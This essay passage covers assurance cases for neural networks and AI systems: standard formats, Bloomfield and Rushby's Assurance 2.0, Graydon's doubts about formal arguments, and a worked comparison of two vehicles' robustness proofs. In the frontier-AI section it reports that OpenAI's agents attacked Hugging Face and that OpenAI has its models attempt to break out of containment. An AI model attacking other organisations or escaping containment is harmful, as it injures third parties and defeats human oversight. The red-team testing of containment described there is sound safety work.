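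A shared file format makes cases a little easier still to compare. The Object Management Group, an industry standards body, publishes the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), which defines a case in terms of claims, evidence and the arguments that link them. GSN diagrams fit this model. If two developers submit their cases in SACM form, the assessor can load both into the same program and list every claim that has no evidence. However, developers still write the claims in their own words, so both cases could state that "the network is robust" when one developer means robust to sensor noise and the other means robust to snow.

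Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a stricter record for each piece of evidence. The record contains a property name, a description, a metric, a value, a link to the evidence with a hash of the component, and the context in which the result holds. In the paper's example, an image classifier has a value of 0.85 for "accuracy under AutoAttack (epsilon = 0.5)", and the context lists the network's architecture, the dataset and the version of PyTorch. Reporting only "85% robust" would omit the metric and the context.

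Zhao calls the record a "formal safety assertion", which could mislead an assessor. The example records a test rather than a proof, because AutoAttack is a set of attacks on a network. A voting ensemble can also be less robust than either of its models. Zhao suggests that an ensemble of two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 could conservatively receive the lower score. But if the ensemble answers only when both models agree, its true score could be as low as 0.4, because both models might be right on only 40% of images (0.8 + 0.6 − 1).

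Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby tried to standardise the reasoning itself. Their *Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto* (2020) builds arguments from a small set of steps, each justified by side-claims. Two of these steps are useful for the steering case. Concretion makes a vague claim precise, so "the steering is safe" might become "the correction never exceeds 1.5 degrees". Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, so a claim about the vehicle's program might become a claim about the network file. The side-claim for that substitution is goal 5, that the program and the file match closely enough. A developer who follows the method has to state this claim, so an assessor can compare how two developers supported it.

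Assurance 2.0 also asks whether the evidence can distinguish a true claim from a false one. One common measure is the ratio

P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose a cautious verifier reports "verified" for 60% of true properties and 0.1% of false ones. It is 600 times as likely to report "verified" when a property is true as when it is false, so its proofs are strong evidence. Another tool reports "verified" for 95% of true properties but also for 30% of false ones, a ratio of only about 3. The second tool would report more successes, but each would be much weaker evidence. Estimating these figures requires test problems with known answers, such as those in SoundnessBench, and a tool may perform differently on the developer's network.

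The method calls for an argument so complete that no new information is likely to change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby call such an argument indefeasible. Two assessors therefore have the same question to answer, but they may still disagree about which surprises are likely.

### Graydon's doubts about formal arguments

Some researchers want to write the whole argument in formal logic, so that a computer can check the argument as well as the proof it contains. Patrick Graydon, then at NASA, questioned this in *Formal Assurance Arguments: A Solution in Search of a Problem?* (2015), which surveyed the proposals and examined which errors formal logic could eliminate. Graydon found it unclear whether formalisation would improve assurance arguments, or whether any improvement would be worth the cost. Formalisation could even make review worse by limiting the audience to people who can read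 logic. For example, a tyre engineer who could immediately see that an assumption about wet roads is false might miss the error if the assumption were written in symbols.

A short example illustrates the difficulty. Let R(n) mean "network n is robust" and S(n) mean "network n is safe in snow". From the premises

R(n), and R(n) ⇒ S(n)

a theorem prover will correctly derive S(n). But if the evidence for R(n) concerns small sensor errors, while the engineer who wrote the second premise was thinking of bad weather, the conclusion has no support. The logic is valid and the argument is worthless. The mistake lies in the meaning of one word, and the computer never sees that meaning.

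Graydon and Michael Holloway later raised a related objection to putting numbers on confidence. Their *Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017) showed that the techniques can give implausible results, and found little evidence that practitioners could rely on them. The 80% figure for the steering case has the same weakness. The arithmetic is correct, but nothing in the case shows that the assessor's confidence in each goal should be 95% rather than 85%. At 85%, the minimum would fall to 40%.

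Supporters of more formal arguments can reply that they want to divide the work between machines and assessors, not replace the assessors. Rushby separates doubts about the logic, which a machine can settle, from doubts about the evidence, which need human judgement. In later work on Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby require each step to be deductive but keep the claims in ordinary language, so the tyre engineer can still read them. Formal checking is also good at finding contradictions in long documents. If a case assumes on page 40 that the drift stays in [−1, 1] but allows it to reach 1.5 on page 400, a solver can find the conflict immediately, while a tired reviewer may miss it.

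The reply addresses the worry about the audience better than the worry about benefits. Graydon called for experiments, and one would be easy to design. Researchers could plant the same errors in several assurance cases, give half the assessors a formal version and the others a plain one, and count the errors each group finds. They would need to include errors of meaning as well as logic, because a test with only logical errors would favour the formal version.

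### Tools that regenerate a case

A more modest use of formalisation is to keep an argument up to date. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that rewrites part of a GSN diagram whenever a proof changes. The paper's example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. The robot slows down when the dose passes one threshold, halts when it passes a higher one, and ends the mission if its battery runs low.

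The engineers use two verification tools, PRISM, which calculates probabilities in a model with random events, and FDR4, which checks the robot's control logic, written in a notation called RoboChart. When a PRISM property or result changes, the plugin regenerates the matching goals and evidence, but engineers still have to link the FDR4 results by hand. A case that uses several verifiers can therefore be current in one part and out of date in another, unless the framework requires a version and date for every result.

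The wider design also covers the robot in service, although Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far built only the design stage. A goal could include a condition for a monitor to check, a minimum level of confidence, and an estimate of how much work new evidence would take. If the monitor found that an assumption had failed, the goal would be marked as reopened. Assessors could then easily see how two deployments differ, since the same goal might still be closed at one site but reopened at another where the radiation sensor has become unreliable.

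Automatic updates can also hide a change that an assessor would want to know about. Suppose a developer cannot prove that the robot completes its patrol with probability at least 0.99, and lowers the requirement to 0.95. The tool would produce a new diagram in which the proof supports the goal. Consistency between an argument and its proof is valuable, but the assessor also needs a list of what changed since the last version and why.

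### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of the most advanced AI models have begun to use safety cases too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as a way for developers to explain why a model is safe enough for a particular release or use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

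Much of the evidence OpenAI describes is about containment and monitoring. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI cut its training clusters off from the internet, and it now has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These attempts resemble a search for counterexamples, in that a successful escape proves the containment has a hole, but a failed attempt doesn't show that a better attacker would fail too. Formal verification might suit parts of the containment claim, such as "the firewall rules allow no route from a training machine to the internet". A developer would still need evidence that the hardware follows the rules and that no other cable links the machines to the internet.

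*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper by safety engineers at the University of York, finds significant limitations in the safety cases that alignment researchers have sketched, and reworks one as a case study.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies. Many of these rely on tests and attacks, and the paper lists about three times as many studies under empirical evidence as under formal methods. The review found that studies often did not specify how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was, and that at most 10% linked claims to monitoring after deployment. Organisations also used the same terms, including "robustness claim", to mean different things.

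Their proposal gives each kind of evidence its own quality criteria. For formal evidence, these match the claims in the steering argument closely.

| Quality criterion | Where it appears in the steering case | What two developers could still do differently |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is sound | Goals 3 and 4 | Submit a certificate, or rely on the verifier's reputation |
| The tool is qualified | Goal 4 | Qualify it for different uses |
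| The verified model matches the implemented system | Goal 5 | Allow for rounding, or ignore it |
| The assumptions are traceable | Goals 2 and 6 | Trace them to measurements, or to an engineer's estimate |
| The proofs cover the critical properties | The choice of goal 1 | Select different properties |

The criteria list the points for an assessor to examine without naming a verifier. They do not set a pass mark, so two assessors could examine the same points and reach different verdicts, but they could at least identify which point they disagreed on.

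Many AI safety cases claim only that a new system is no worse than an old one. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often do not say whether anyone ever showed the old system to be safe. Also, if each new version is allowed to fail 2% more often than the last, ten versions can all pass while the failure rate rises by 22% (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). An assessor needs a fixed reference to notice this, just as they need a common radius to compare two robustness results.

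Lawmakers who rely on outside auditors can leave them with the same problem. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Each organisation would have had to present its own plan for ensuring acceptable mitigation of risk, so two certified models could have met quite different tests. In the UK, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published under the previous government, counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and called for independent assessors to make up more of it. Common criteria are more necessary when there are many assessors, because a developer can choose whom to hire.

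### Two deployments of one network

An open framework leaves much unsettled, as two invented deployments show. A small network takes 20 distance readings, in metres, and decides whether the path ahead of a vehicle is clear or blocked. One company installs it on vehicle A in a dry warehouse, and another installs it on vehicle B in a cold store. Under the framework, each company must "demonstrate robustness by formal verification", and both comply.

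| | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Produces proof certificates | Faster, but produces no certificates |
| Reported radius | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Test points | 500 from the warehouse | 1,000 from the cold store |
| Reported result | 450 verified (90%) | 960 verified (96%) |
| Hardware | Ordinary processor, single precision | Graphics processor, half precision |

If both limits apply to each reading separately, vehicle A's property is stricter than B's, even though B has a radius six times as large and a higher share of proofs. The radii are in different units: A's developer divided the readings by the sensors' 10-metre range, so 0.02 means 20 centimetres, while B's developer worked in metres, so 0.12 means 12 centimetres. A proof for 20 centimetres also covers 12, so the assessor can conclude that the network is robust at B's radius around A's 450 points. B's proofs don't cover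 changes of 20 centimetres. If B's developer instead measured straight-line distance across all 20 readings, B's property is weaker still, because when every reading changes by the same amount, each can move by less than 3 centimetres.

The percentages are no easier to compare. The points come from different places, and neither developer reports whether they left out readings that the network got wrong. The assessor also does not know whether the results for the remaining 50 points in one case and 40 in the other were unknown or violated. A separate program can check each of A's certificates, but the assessor has to trust B's verifier or run it again. Both sets of proofs describe a function of real numbers, and rounding errors in B's half-precision arithmetic can be about 8,000 times as large as in A's. Without an analysis of rounding, the assessor cannot tell how many proofs hold on either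 vehicle.

So the assessor can confirm that both developers followed the framework and that A's certificates are valid, but cannot compare how robust the two vehicles' networks are, even though both vehicles use the same network. If neither record includes a hash of the file, the assessor also cannot establish that the networks are the same.

Now suppose the framework fixes the specification and what developers must report, but still lets each developer choose a verifier. The network must give the correct answer whenever each reading changes by at most 15 centimetres. Both developers check the same 1,000 points, half from each site. They report every result, the hash of the network file, the tool's version and settings, and an analysis of rounding on their own hardware.

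| Result | Vehicle A's verifier | Vehicle B's verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 860 | 900 |
| Violated | 40 | 40 |
| Unknown | 100 | 60 |

The hashes match, so both verifiers analysed the same network for the same property, and every proof or counterexample applies to both files. B's extra 40 proofs come from a stronger verifier and don't mean that its vehicle is safer. The assessor can also combine the results. If both tools found violations at the same 40 points and neither could resolve another 20, at least one tool has verified each of the other 940. The network is therefore robust around at least 940 and at most 960 of the points, a narrower range than either developer could show alone.

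The strength of the evidence still varies from point to point. A's certificates cover 860 points, and B's developer can use them too. The other 80 proofs come only from B's verifier. The assessor might accept them if that verifier is qualified and otherwise treat those points as unknown.

The rounding analysis reveals a real difference between the vehicles. Suppose it confirms 935 of the 940 proofs for A's processor but only 700 for B's. The network may still behave correctly at the other 240 points on vehicle B, but B's developer has not shown this. Switching B to single precision might allow the analysis to confirm most of the remaining proofs without any change to the network or the verifier.

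One drawback of the common radius is that it can be too small for some sites. If the warehouse sensors are accurate to within 10 centimetres, a radius of 15 centimetres covers their errors. In the cold store, frost can shift a reading by 25 centimetres, so proofs at the same radius do not cover vehicle B's sensor errors. Setting the radius separately for each site would solve that problem but make the results incomparable again. A framework could have every developer report two results, one at the shared radius and one at the largest sensor error measured on site. The assessor would use the shared result to compare deployments and the local one to decide whether each vehicle may enter service.

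Even then, both results cover only readings close to those recorded in 1,000 situations. A fallen pallet at an unusual angle could produce readings far from all of them. The assessor would have to judge that risk from tests, monitoring and the rest of each case, including how often people walk in front of the vehicle.
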